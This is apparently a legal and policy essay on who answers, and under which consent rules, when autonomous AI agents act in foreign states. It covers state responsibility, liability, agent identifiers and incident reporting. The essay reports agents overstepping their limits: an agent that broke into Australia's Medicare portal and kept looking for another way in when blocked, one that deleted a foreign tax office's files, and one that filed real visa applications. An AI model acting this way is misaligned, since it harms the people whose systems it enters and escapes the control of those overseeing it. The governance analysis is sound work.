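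Governments that want their own AI industry can reply that a home state may cut off access as well. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's models, then withdrew the order on 30 June after the company agreed to new safeguards. *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem* describes this as the first time Washington had applied those controls to model access rather than chips. The episode gives other countries a reason to want a domestic supplier, but it doesn't justify calling a purchasing preference a safety rule.

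Censorship is the most serious objection to licensing, because a state that can refuse a licence can refuse it over what a service says. China tests services for political content as well as safety, and a foreign company must pass both parts. Democracies strengthen China's position when they insist on the same power to admit or exclude AI services. Human rights law offers a partial reply, since the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows limits on expression only where they are set by law and necessary for a legitimate aim, such as protecting public health or other people's rights. Requiring agents to report break-ins easily meets that standard, but requiring them to promote the ruling party's values does not. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it.

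Trade law has also done little to limit censorship. In 2009 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against China's practice of letting only state-approved companies import foreign books and films. But the United States had not challenged China's right to inspect the content, and had suggested that the Chinese government do all the inspecting itself, so China could comply with the ruling and keep censoring.

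## Who answers when an agent acts abroad without permission?

A regulator that licenses an AI service knows which company must comply with the licence, but when an agent enters a foreign system without permission, the host state has to find out who ran it and then find a rule that holds someone responsible. The responsible party could be a government that deployed the agent, the developer's home state, a country whose territory the agent operated from, or the company and its staff.

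### Governments that run their own agents

Under international law, a state answers only for conduct attributable to it. Article 4 of the Articles on State Responsibility attributes to a state the official acts of its organs, which include its army, police, intelligence services and regional governments. Article 5 adds the acts of outside bodies to which the law gives some governmental power, but only while they are using that power. If a government hands border checks to a private firm, it answers for the AI agent that screens travellers but not for the one that writes the firm's advertisements.

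Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ applies it strictly. The United States had paid, armed and trained the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but in 1986 the Court declined to attribute their abuses to it, because the evidence did not show that it had controlled the operations in which they committed them. Funding a hacking firm therefore doesn't make a government responsible for everything the firm's agents do. The host state has to show that the government ordered or controlled the particular intrusion.

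Article 11 covers conduct that a state later adopts as its own. The ICJ held that the militants' occupation of the US embassy in Tehran, which began in November 1979, became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and the authorities decided to prolong it. The court did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran. A state would probably be responsible in the same way if its intelligence service found a company's AI agent inside a foreign ministry's systems and took over the agent's access.

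Under Article 7, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, and of bodies exercising governmental power, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In 1914 Mexican officers demanded money from Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman in Mexico City, and shot him when he did not pay. Nobody had ordered them to, but a claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had used their rank and barracks to do it.

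An AI agent is neither an organ nor an official, but the state that runs it is still responsible for its actions. If a defence ministry runs the agent, the ministry is acting and the agent is its tool, as a missile would be. If a court instead compared the agent to a disobedient soldier, Article 7 would apply, with the same result. In the earlier example, South Korea is therefore responsible for its agent deleting tax records in Kenya, although the ministry had only told the agent to recover stolen files.

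In an article for International Law Blog, Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, relies on Article 7 to conclude that a state deploying AI cyber tools takes on responsibility for their reasonably foreseeable consequences. But foreseeability bears on whether the state broke a particular rule and on how much it has to pay. It is not part of the test for attribution, so a ministry can't disown its agent by proving that nobody could have predicted what the agent did.

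A government is harder to hold responsible when it hires a contractor. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. Suppose the South Korean ministry had paid a security company to recover its files and left the company to run the agent. Kenya would then have to prove that the ministry controlled the operation itself, or that South Korean law had given the company governmental power. This gives governments a reason to outsource, because the agent could delete the same folder without any state being responsible.

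Even a host state that can prove attribution may have no court to go to. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has made a general declaration accepting it.

### The developer's home state

A private company's conduct is not attributed to its home state, but the state can still be responsible under the duty of due diligence for failing to control the company.

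Corfu Channel is the leading case on due diligence. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain never proved who had laid the mines. But Albania kept a close watch on the channel, and its lookouts could have seen anyone laying mines so near the coast. In 1949 the ICJ concluded that Albania must have known about the minefield and was responsible because it had not warned the ships.

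The Court would not presume that Albania knew about the mines merely because they were in its waters. But it let Britain rely on indirect evidence, because a victim state cannot investigate on another state's territory. Australia likewise cannot investigate data centres in the United States.

The Court also held that Britain violated Albania's sovereignty when its navy swept the channel without Albania's consent three weeks after the explosions. The sweep was meant partly to secure the mines as evidence. By the same reasoning, a state that suspects a foreign company's agent of a break-in may not send its own agent into the company's servers to copy the logs.

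Lawyers disagree about how much a home state has to know. The Tallinn Manual's experts would hold a state responsible if it should have known that someone was using its territory for a harmful operation, but most did not think the state had to monitor its networks. They also limited this responsibility to operations with serious adverse consequences for another state.

In 2001 the International Law Commission adopted articles on preventing transboundary harm that require much more of the home state. A hazardous activity needs the state's prior authorisation. Before deciding, the state must have the risk assessed, notify the countries likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their replies. The risk alone triggers these duties, so nobody has to prove that the government knew of a particular incident. If the articles covered the testing of AI agents, the United States would have had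 to consult other countries before OpenAI's tests.

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm probably don't cover an AI agent that acts abroad without permission. They apply only to activities that risk causing significant harm "through their physical consequences", such as pollution from a chemical plant. An agent that opened the gates of a foreign dam might be covered, but one that read program files would not. The articles are also not a treaty, and they call on governments to notify the countries at risk, which a government could hardly do for an agent that may visit any website.

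Governments disagree on whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Japan accept that it does. New Zealand said in 2020 that it was not yet convinced, and Britain doubts it too. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found the state practice and legal conviction needed to show a general obligation. The US position matters most for AI agents because most of the leading developers are American.

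The knowledge requirement will become easier to meet. Before the summer of 2026, a home government could plausibly have said it did not know that a company's tests might lead to break-ins abroad. That claim will be much harder to make in the next case, at least if the same company is testing in the same way.

### Countries whose territory the agent works from

An agent may also run on machines in a country that is neither its developer's home nor its target. The closest precedent is the German case over the US air base at Ramstein and its role in American drone strikes in Yemen. Pilots in the United States steered the drones through a satellite relay station at the base, because the curve of the Earth blocks a direct signal.

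Two Yemenis who lost relatives in an August 2012 strike sued the German government for letting the United States use Ramstein air base. In 2019 a court in Münster ordered the government to check whether the US strikes that relied on the base complied with international law and, if necessary, to press the United States to comply. The Federal Administrative Court overturned this order in 2020, and the two men complained to the Constitutional Court.

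That court rejected their complaint on 15 July 2025, but it did accept that Germany can owe protection to foreigners abroad when another state endangers their lives. The duty arises only if two conditions are met:

- the danger has a sufficient connection to German state authority
- there is a serious danger that the other state is systematically violating international humanitarian law or human rights law

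The complaint failed because it did not establish a danger of systematic violations, so the judges did not need to decide whether the relay station was a sufficient connection. They gave the government room to judge the US interpretation of the law, including the US criteria for whom it may attack, and found the government's assessment defensible.

The judgment gives a host state little help with commercial agents that act without permission. The duty comes from German constitutional law, and Germany owes it to the people in danger, so Yemen could not have relied on it. A data centre that an Irish company rents to a US developer has a much weaker connection to the Irish state than a military base has to the government that allows it. The test also requires systematic violations that endanger lives, so a single intrusion into computer files would not meet it. The judgment would matter more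 if a government let an ally run AI targeting software from a base on its territory and evidence of unlawful strikes accumulated.

A country with ordinary commercial servers is more likely to be responsible under the Corfu Channel rule. Once the victim tells it which server the agent is using, it can no longer plead ignorance if it does nothing. But the victim has to trace the agent to the right country while the agent is still running there.

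### The company and its staff

Hacking laws mostly punish people who meant to break in. Section 478.1 of Australia's federal *Criminal Code Act 1995* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 1995) makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence. The accused must have caused the access, intended to cause it and known that it was unauthorised. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, warns that intention could be difficult to prove when a model acts on its own.

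Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed in *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (Bernardone, 2026), calls AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind". An agent has no legal personality, so in law it cannot intend or know anything, and the prosecutor must prove what the person or company behind it intended.

A related offence, section 477.2, covers changing data in a way that impairs a computer. Potts Lawyers' *Unauthorised Modification Of Data To Cause Impairment* explains that recklessness about the impairment is enough, but the accused must know that the change is unauthorised. Australian law also lets a prosecutor prove a company's fault by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. This helps where managers ignored what their staff were doing, but the prosecutor must still show that the company tolerated break-ins, not merely careless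 testing.

US law raises the same problem. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, argue that a developer could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One of its offences is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage. They say that giving a capable model a hacking task, with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet, could count as reckless. They cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers in 1988 and did damage he had not directed. They also cite a 2021 ruling that let a claim go ahead against Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage.

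Both cases help less than they seem to, because the access was intended. Morris meant his program to enter computers he had no right to use and was careless only about the damage, and Porsche meant to send its update. Recklessness about damage does not remove the requirement that somebody intended the access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended it. The argument is strongest for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had set those models a hacking task, and much weaker for the Medicare portal, where the agent was answering a question about health spending. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

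In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order changes how much effort prosecutors put into these cases, but it does not change Congress's definition of the offence.

An agent may commit a crime while pursuing a lawful goal its user gave it, even though neither the user nor the developer had a guilty mind. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls this a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Krook rejects punishing the agent as impractical. He would make developers strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault, for public harm and systemic risks, and users strictly liable for commonly known risks. Knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards would be an offence that requires intent. Strict liability would close the gap, but it would also punish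 a developer that had done everything it reasonably could.

California's AB 316 bars defendants in civil suits from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm" if they developed, modified or used the system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the prohibition narrow.

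AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable. The person suing still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, and the company may still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. A developer that might once have simply blamed its agent can make nearly the same argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, but it now has to produce evidence about its testing and safeguards. The law has no effect in criminal cases.

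### Failing to prevent harm

Australia is considering a criminal offence that would avoid the question of intent. According to Bot Mutiny, the rapid review's eighth recommendation is that the Attorney-General's Department explore a standalone "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply when a company is responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps ...". The department would also consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulations. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

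Australia already has an offence of this kind for bribery. Under a law in force since September 2024, a company commits a crime if an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent it. That offence depends on a person who meant to pay a bribe. With an AI agent there may be no such person, so the law would have to define "harmful conduct" by what the agent did. Parliament would have to decide whether reading a few non-public files is harmful enough, or whether somebody must lose money, privacy or a service.

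Developers can fairly object that a court will judge their precautions with hindsight and that they cannot predict everything a new model will do, but some precautions don't depend on prediction. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Bernardone that preventing such break-ins can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. That works well for internal tests, such as the one that led to the Medicare breach, but not for a commercial agent whose customers pay for it to use the web.

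Walsh also wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to matter. The recommendation as worded is aimed at companies.

### The routes open to Australia

Australia had an unusually strong factual case over the Medicare portal because OpenAI had admitted that the agent was its own and that the access was unauthorised. Even so, Australia had no easy way to pursue the case.

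| Whom Australia could pursue | On what basis | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| United States, as acting state | Attribution | No sign that a US organ ran, ordered or adopted the agent |
| United States, as home state | Due diligence | No sign that it knew; it doubts the duty exists; the harm was slight |
| Another state that hosted the agent | Due diligence | Australia would need to know where the agent ran, and to have told that state in time |
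| OpenAI's staff | Australian hacking offences | Intent; extradition |
| OpenAI, in a criminal court | The same offences | Intent; collecting a fine |
| OpenAI, in a civil court | Negligence or a similar claim | Foreseeability; little measurable loss |

On 24 September Albanese said the inquiry would examine whether Australia could charge OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian was reporting that the company would not face criminal penalties. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the breach would have been a crime under the proposed laws.

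If Australian prosecutors had gone ahead, they would have needed evidence from OpenAI's records. The company's first email offered "supporting evidence", according to Information Age. But police could not have used Australia's CLOUD Act agreement with the United States to check the company's version of events against its full logs, because the Act forbids foreign governments from using such agreements to target US citizens or companies. They would have had to request the logs through mutual legal assistance and wait for a response.

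Extradition applies to people, so Australia could not have extradited OpenAI. It would have had to name an employee and show that what the employee did was a serious crime in both countries. The need for a crime in both countries could also weaken the new offence. If Australia makes it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model and the United States does not, an American executive who stays at home is unlikely to be extradited to face the charge.

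Money can be easier to recover. Courts in California will generally enforce a foreign judgment that they classify as damages but not one they classify as a fine. OpenAI sells its products in Australia, so the Australian government could collect a fine from its income there or restrict its business until it paid. A developer with no customers in the country could ignore the fine.

Services Australia could instead sue in California, where it would not need to have a judgment recognised and AB 316 would apply. It would have to show what it had lost. The agent read files and left a small test file on the server, so most of the loss would be the cost of investigating. California's supreme court held in 2003 that unwanted electronic messages are not a trespass to a computer unless they damage it or impair its use, so a trespass claim over an intrusion that did neither would be hard to win.

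Many of these obstacles disappear when the home state prosecutes. In *CDPP v TK* (2018), heard in the Children's Court of Victoria, a young person pleaded guilty to offences under sections 477.2 and 478.1 over unauthorised access to a large American corporation's network. The defendant was already in Australia, so no extradition was needed. US prosecutors could likewise prosecute a break-in to a computer in Australia, because the US hacking law covers foreign computers that affect American commerce or communications. They would still have to prove intent, and Australia could not compel them to prosecute.

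### Agent identifiers

The victims of the 2026 incidents often could not tell whose agent they were dealing with. An agent identifier, a credential that ties an agent to a registered person or company, would help them find out.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a national identifier system that China planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. Several of them work for organisations building it. They argue that an injured party needs two links before a court can give a remedy, one from the action to the agent and one from the agent to a legally responsible person. Watching an agent closely provides neither link, because "one can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail" and still have nobody to sue.

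In the Chinese system, an owner proves their identity once to the Ministry of Public Security, then registers each agent. Each agent uses a cryptographic key to sign requests to services that demand a signature. The ministry knows who the owner is but not which agents they have. The State Information Center, another government body, knows which agents belong to a pseudonym but not whose pseudonym it is. Shops and websites get neither piece of information. An authority that wants to identify the owner has to obtain both through legal process. He and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is procedural and that a state able to compel both bodies can identify anyone.

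The signature would not have stopped the Medicare breach, because a service has to ask for one and the portal was a public website. An agent that gets in through a software flaw also doesn't need to present its credentials. A developer could reduce the problem by attaching the identifier to all traffic that leaves its network, where the agent can't remove it. If OpenAI had done this, Australia could have identified the company from the portal's own records on the day of the breach, without waiting for an email. Registered owners can also be fronts, as He and colleagues point out, so an identifier may lead to a real person who had nothing to do with the decision.

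Identifiers are much less useful across borders. If Services Australia found a Chinese identifier in its logs, it would have to ask Beijing to identify the holder, and China would decide under its own law whether to do so. A Chinese website would likewise have little reason to trust a certificate from an American company's private registry. He et al. predict that the agent economy will split between countries according to whether they trust each other's legal process.

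The European Union's rules on electronic identity avoid this by requiring member states to accept each other's identity schemes once the schemes have passed a joint review. Signature services from outside the EU get equal legal status only if the EU has recognised them. Number plates similarly work abroad because countries agreed by treaty on how to display them and many let each other's police look up the owner. For AI agents' identifiers to work abroad, governments would have to accept foreign signatures as evidence and promise to name the owner within a fixed time when another country asks. Without that promise, the host state would learn little more from an identifier than which government to contact.

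## Which consent rule should govern autonomous agents abroad?

A consent rule settles whether someone should contact the host state before an agent acts there, while an agent identifier can help the host identify whom to contact after a break-in. Existing law requires the host's permission for an armed drone but not for a visit to a public web page. For much of what lies between these extremes, governments disagree or have no rule.

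States have at least five options for a consent rule, and already use versions of all five for other purposes. The wording below adapts those precedents to AI agents. That wording, the verdicts on the four test cases and the combination that follows from them are inferences that no government or court has adopted.

### Five candidate rules

1. Case-by-case permission: an agent may act in a host state only if an official with authority has expressly agreed beforehand to that action, on that system or in that place, at that time. No answer means no.
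2. Notice with a deadline: whoever deploys the agent sends the host a description of the action a fixed time in advance. If the host neither objects nor asks a question by the deadline, the action may go ahead.
3. Standing permission: the host publishes conditions, and any agent that meets them may act without asking. The host may change the conditions or withdraw its permission at any time.
4. Report and pay: nobody needs permission. Whoever deploys the agent must tell the host promptly on learning that it has entered a non-public system or caused harm, and must pay for the harm even if nobody was at fault.
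5. Fixed bans: some actions are unlawful whatever the host agrees to. This rule permits nothing by itself, so it has to accompany one of the others.

A treaty would bind only states. For commercial agents, each government would have to write the rule into its domestic law.

Case-by-case permission protects the host state best because the acting state must explain what it intends, and the host's answer leaves a record of who agreed to what. If the CIA had asked Pakistan to approve each drone strike and received an answer, lawyers would have had far less to argue about. But the rule requires someone to know the agent's next action in advance, and a ministry that had to approve each step would in effect be operating the agent.

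Under a rule of notice with a deadline, the host state's silence counts as consent, so a slow ministry cannot block something useful through neglect. Coastal states accepted this rule for marine research and have mostly answered the requests. Its weakness is that it favours anyone who sends more notices than the host can read.

Standing permission is attractive mainly because the host decides once, when it has time to think, and agents can then work at their own speed on terms that everyone can read. However, the conditions have to anticipate what agents will do. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic test agent that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the agent found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications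 between May and August 2026. The website was open to the public, so a condition about access would not have stopped the agent.

Of the five rules, only report and pay covers actions nobody foresaw, such as the 2026 intrusions. It also has a good precedent in space law. Satellites may pass over any country without permission, but under a 1972 treaty the launching state must pay for damage on the ground whether or not it was careless. When a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars.

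The objection to relying on payments is that money does not restore a state's authority over its own territory, and a rich deployer could treat the payments as an entry fee. The rule also depends on someone admitting responsibility. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available AI models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The person who releases such a worm will not notify the host state, and the developer whose model it uses may never find out.

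The argument for fixed bans, which apply even when the host state consents, is that the consenting government is seldom the one harmed. Under international law, no host can permit torture, for the same reason. A list of banned acts would be hard to write, because each negotiating state will strike out whatever it hopes to do, and a long list would deny weak governments help they may reasonably want.

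### An armed drone that selects its targets

In this test case, a state wants to fly drones over a neighbouring country to attack an armed group, and software chooses whom to attack. Under a strict rule of case-by-case permission, a host official would approve each strike, as Yemen's government said it did for piloted drones. The software would propose targets instead of choosing them. The acting state would lose some of the speed that made it want the software, but it has no right to that speed in another country.

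The other ways of granting permission work poorly. Silence is weak evidence that a host agrees to killing, as the CIA's unanswered faxes show. Standing permission fails because the host can't see whether the software follows the conditions, and the strikes that followed Pakistan's refusal show that withdrawing permission may have no effect. Report and pay is not an option because the UN Charter prohibits the force itself.

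Fixed bans matter most for armed autonomous drones because the people below have not agreed to their use. The International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states since 2021 to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Under that ban, no host state could authorise a drone that selects human targets itself, and host consent would matter only for aircraft whose targets a person chooses.

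### A state's defensive cyber agent

The South Korean agent that followed an intruder to servers in Portugal and Kenya is the second test. Case-by-case permission would take hours at best, and the intruder may need only minutes to move the stolen files. Notice with a deadline has the same flaw, because a deadline short enough for the agent to catch the intruder would pass before a ministry could read the notice.

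Standing permission works better if its terms are narrow. Portugal could publish a rule that allows defence agencies of listed countries to record where a trail leads on a Portuguese server, requires them to alert a contact point open all night, and forbids them to delete anything. The contact point could then have the server taken offline. Under similar terms in Kenya, the tax office would have kept its folder. States would probably offer this only to governments they trust, so an agent would still have to stop at every other country's border.

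Governments with strong hacking services may prefer report and pay, which would let them carry on almost as they do now. Kenya would benefit by learning of the deletion at once and recovering the cost of two days without tax bills. But it would give up the African Union's position that the login itself was unlawful. Report and pay is better kept as a fallback for agents that stray by accident. Fixed bans could protect systems where two days' disruption might kill someone or decide an election.

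### A program that removes malware worldwide

A program that cleans infected computers in every country is the easiest of the four to describe in advance, provided it does the same thing on each machine. The police can tell a government which malware they will delete, with what command and on what date, so notice with a deadline suits this program. That rule would probably also let the police clean more machines than case-by-case permission, which limited the PlugX operation to ten countries.

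States would have to agree by treaty that silence after notice counts as consent. Notice would also not work if the program were an agent that devised its own repair on each machine, because no one could specify in advance what the host was agreeing to. Standing permission has the same limit. A country could allow the removal of any malware on a shared list with a command that another state has tested, but not with whatever method an agent chooses.

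Requiring police to report and pay for the damage they cause fails here because the damage would be small and spread across many victims. A dentist whose computer stops working on a Sunday afternoon has no reason to suspect a foreign police force, and the police would not learn of the failure either. A fixed ban on accessing machines that run medical or industrial equipment would prevent the worst accidents.

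### A commercial research agent

A rule that requires notifying a government first is impractical for a research agent, which operates in too many countries too quickly. Standing permission already governs most of its work, through websites' terms and the conditions that states place on selling AI services.

Those permissions don't cover actions that neither the site nor the agent's developer expected, as in the Medicare breach, so a report-and-pay rule must then apply. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the breach promptly to Services Australia and pay for the investigation, without anyone having to prove what people at the company intended.

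| Rule | Armed drone that selects targets | Defensive cyber agent | Malware removal worldwide | Commercial research agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case permission | Works if a host official approves each strike | Fails: too slow | Lawful, but leaves most machines infected | Fails: too many requests |
| Notice with a deadline | Fails: silence is no evidence of agreement to killing | Fails: too slow | Works for a fixed program, under a treaty | Fails: too many notices |
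| Standing permission | Fails: the host can't check the software | Works between states that trust each other | Works for a fixed program | Works until the agent strays |
| Report and pay | Fails: the force itself is unlawful | Only for accidental entry | Fails: owners may never trace the damage | Works if the developer finds the break-in |
| Fixed bans | Essential | Useful for hospitals and elections | Useful for medical and industrial machines | Add little |

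No single consent rule works in every case, so the choice should depend on what the agent does. Using force should require the host state's permission each time. Entering private networks in another state should require standing permission, or notice and a deadline if the action is fixed in advance. A duty to report and pay should cover anything that goes wrong outside those permissions, and a short list of bans should apply in every case.

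### What governments and researchers have proposed

*AI Agents & Global Governance*, a September 2025 paper from Partnership on AI, holds that existing law requires governments using or regulating agents to respect sovereignty, prevent cross-border harm and protect human rights. It identifies weak enforcement, unclear liability and conflicting national rules as the gaps. The Just Security article about this work recommends that governments and companies test agents before and after release, use systems that detect failures, limit what agents can do by design, keep humans overseeing high-stakes decisions and provide remedies for people harmed.

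Those duties fall on the people who build and run agents, and the host state gets no say beforehand. The duties would make a report-and-pay rule work better. The article also warns that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and an unpredictable agent may cause harm that no one could foresee. Requiring payment regardless of fault would remove that difficulty.

Governments have put most of their effort into reporting. In September 2026 the leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which the President of Finland's office published. It calls for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" and for UN members to explore a new international institution. The signatories include Australia and Kenya but not the United States or China.

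Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made a more detailed proposal in October. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), he suggested that interested countries agree on categories of incident and test a secure way to exchange reports, including reports of near misses. Governments and businesses that use AI would submit reports, as would developers. This would help when a developer stays quiet, as OpenAI did about the German wiki. Finland and Norway promised expert talks but did not set a timetable or say that the pilot would go ahead.

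The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories on 9 November. It calls for "tangible and immediate results" on incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth.

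The US and China, the two largest AI powers, have discussed a channel for warning each other of dangerous AI incidents. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the idea (TechSpot, *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents*, 2026). US officials then announced plans for an incident line, but the presidents' September summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). A line between the US and China would also not help third countries such as Australia.

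Existing reporting laws would not have covered the Medicare breach. Fischer and Presta (2026) find in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-ins. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from the start of 2027 New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours, but all three states define such incidents so narrowly that no known breakout has clearly qualified. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

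The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's definition of a serious incident covers the attack. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* adds that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

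According to Hoefer, the White House said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and an official is designing a process for reporting them to federal agencies. Someone in Washington would still have to pass those reports on to a foreign host state.

### The nuclear model

States have already agreed to notify each other of accidents in another field, nuclear energy. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It took effect within a month because only three states had to agree to be bound, and the United Nations Treaty Series (1986) records that Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the day of adoption. The OECD Nuclear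 Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties.

The convention requires a state to report a reactor accident, including one at a private company's plant, but the state does not need its neighbours' permission to run the reactor. The right-hand column below suggests equivalent rules for AI agents.

| Question | The 1986 convention | An equivalent for AI agents |
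|---|---|---|
| Who must notify? | The state with jurisdiction over the operator | The home state of the developer or deployer |
| What triggers the duty? | A release that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" to another state | Entry into a non-public system in another state, even without damage |
| How soon? | "Forthwith" | Within hours of discovery |
| Who receives the notice? | Affected states, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The host's cyber emergency contact |
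| What must it contain? | The nature, time and place of the accident, then its cause and likely course, with updates | The system, the time, what the agent read or changed, and updates |
| What follows? | Prompt answers to questions, as far as practicable | The same, with the relevant logs |

Two of these provisions address what went wrong in the Medicare case. OpenAI waited because it wanted to understand the facts, but the convention requires only the information available at the time and lets the state provide the rest later. OpenAI also wrote to a public inbox. Under the convention, each party must name a continuously available contact point, and the IAEA keeps the list.

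The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has serious limits as a model because the state where the accident happened decides first whether it matters to other states. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the area around Russia's Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. Because the levels were harmless outside Russia, it could also have argued that the convention did not apply. A harm threshold for AI agents would let home states avoid their obligations in the same way, which is why the suggested trigger is entry.

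The convention also leaves out nuclear weapons. Its list of facilities covers reactors, fuel plants, waste and radioactive materials for civilian uses, and states can choose whether to report other accidents. A treaty on AI agents would almost certainly leave out intelligence services too, since no government will announce that its spies have entered a foreign ministry. A report-and-pay rule could therefore cover OpenAI much more easily than South Korea's defence ministry.

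Enforcement is weak too. Parties may opt out of both arbitration and the ICJ, as the United States and China have done, and may leave the convention on a year's notice. The convention does not provide for compensation, and no government brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl.

The most important difference is that other countries can detect radiation themselves. Swedish instruments picked up the fallout within two days, while Australia heard nothing about the Medicare breach for 83 days. A government can't pass on what its companies haven't noticed, and companies that search less would have less to report, so a convention on agents would also have to require developers to search their own records.

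### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A more ambitious idea is to build consent into the agent. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states deploy agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a chosen treaty. Such a treaty might bar agents from infiltrating important national data networks or otherwise seriously interfering with another government's sovereignty. If South Korea and Kenya had joined a treaty that prohibited deleting files on foreign servers without permission, an agent built to follow it would have left the tax office's folder alone.

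States often refuse arms agreements because inspectors would see too many of their secrets. The article argues that AI agents that police themselves would let a government make a credible promise with less intrusive monitoring. It also argues that the agents' actions should be treated as the deploying state's own, and that the agents need not be made legal persons. The agents would interpret a treaty under the ordinary rules, or under special rules and tribunals that the treaty sets up.

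The article concentrates on agents that states deploy and leaves private ones aside, so the proposal as written would not have covered OpenAI's. It does mention that middle powers could require agents to meet certain standards before entering their markets, which is a form of standing permission.

Treaty-following is better understood as a way to carry out a consent rule than as a rule itself. The treaty still has to specify what needs permission, and governments disagree about whether a quiet intrusion breaches sovereignty at all. The agent would also need facts that no treaty contains, such as which country a server is in and whether that country has agreed. Finally, the agent would have to obey the treaty. When the Medicare portal repeatedly blocked OpenAI's agent, the agent kept looking for another way in, which gives little reason to think a written prohibition would have stopped it.

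A government that wants to break the treaty can run a different agent. The proposal would therefore do more to prevent accidents than deliberate breaches, though most cases known so far have been accidents.

### Objections to asking governments

Every rule that depends on permission gives power to governments, some of which don't speak for their people. Ali Abdullah Saleh allowed US strikes in Yemen and helped to hide them from Yemenis. Letting acting states ignore any government they consider unrepresentative would be worse, though, because the strongest states would decide which governments to ignore. A safer rule would respect any government's refusal, since refusing leaves people as they were, but require more for permission that puts lives at risk, such as publication or a vote in parliament.

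Permission may also be bought or forced, and Nigeria's case shows how hard that is to prove. Publishing the conditions helps somewhat, since a government that sells an exception must then do so openly. An expiry date helps more, because it lets the next government decide again. Some poor countries will still make bad bargains, perhaps by opening their networks to foreign testing in return for a data centre, just as governments have always been free to make bad bargains over mines and fishing grounds.

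Censorship is a harder problem. If an agent needed permission to read a public page, every government could decide what foreigners' software may learn about it, as Iran wants to decide who may connect to Starlink. An agent should therefore need permission only to enter a private system or change something, never to read public material or report to its user. Even a duty to notify the government could lead it to a dissident who gave the agent its task. The notice should name the developer and the system, and the user's identity should be disclosed only if a court orders it. This would protect users little in a country whose courts do what the government wants.

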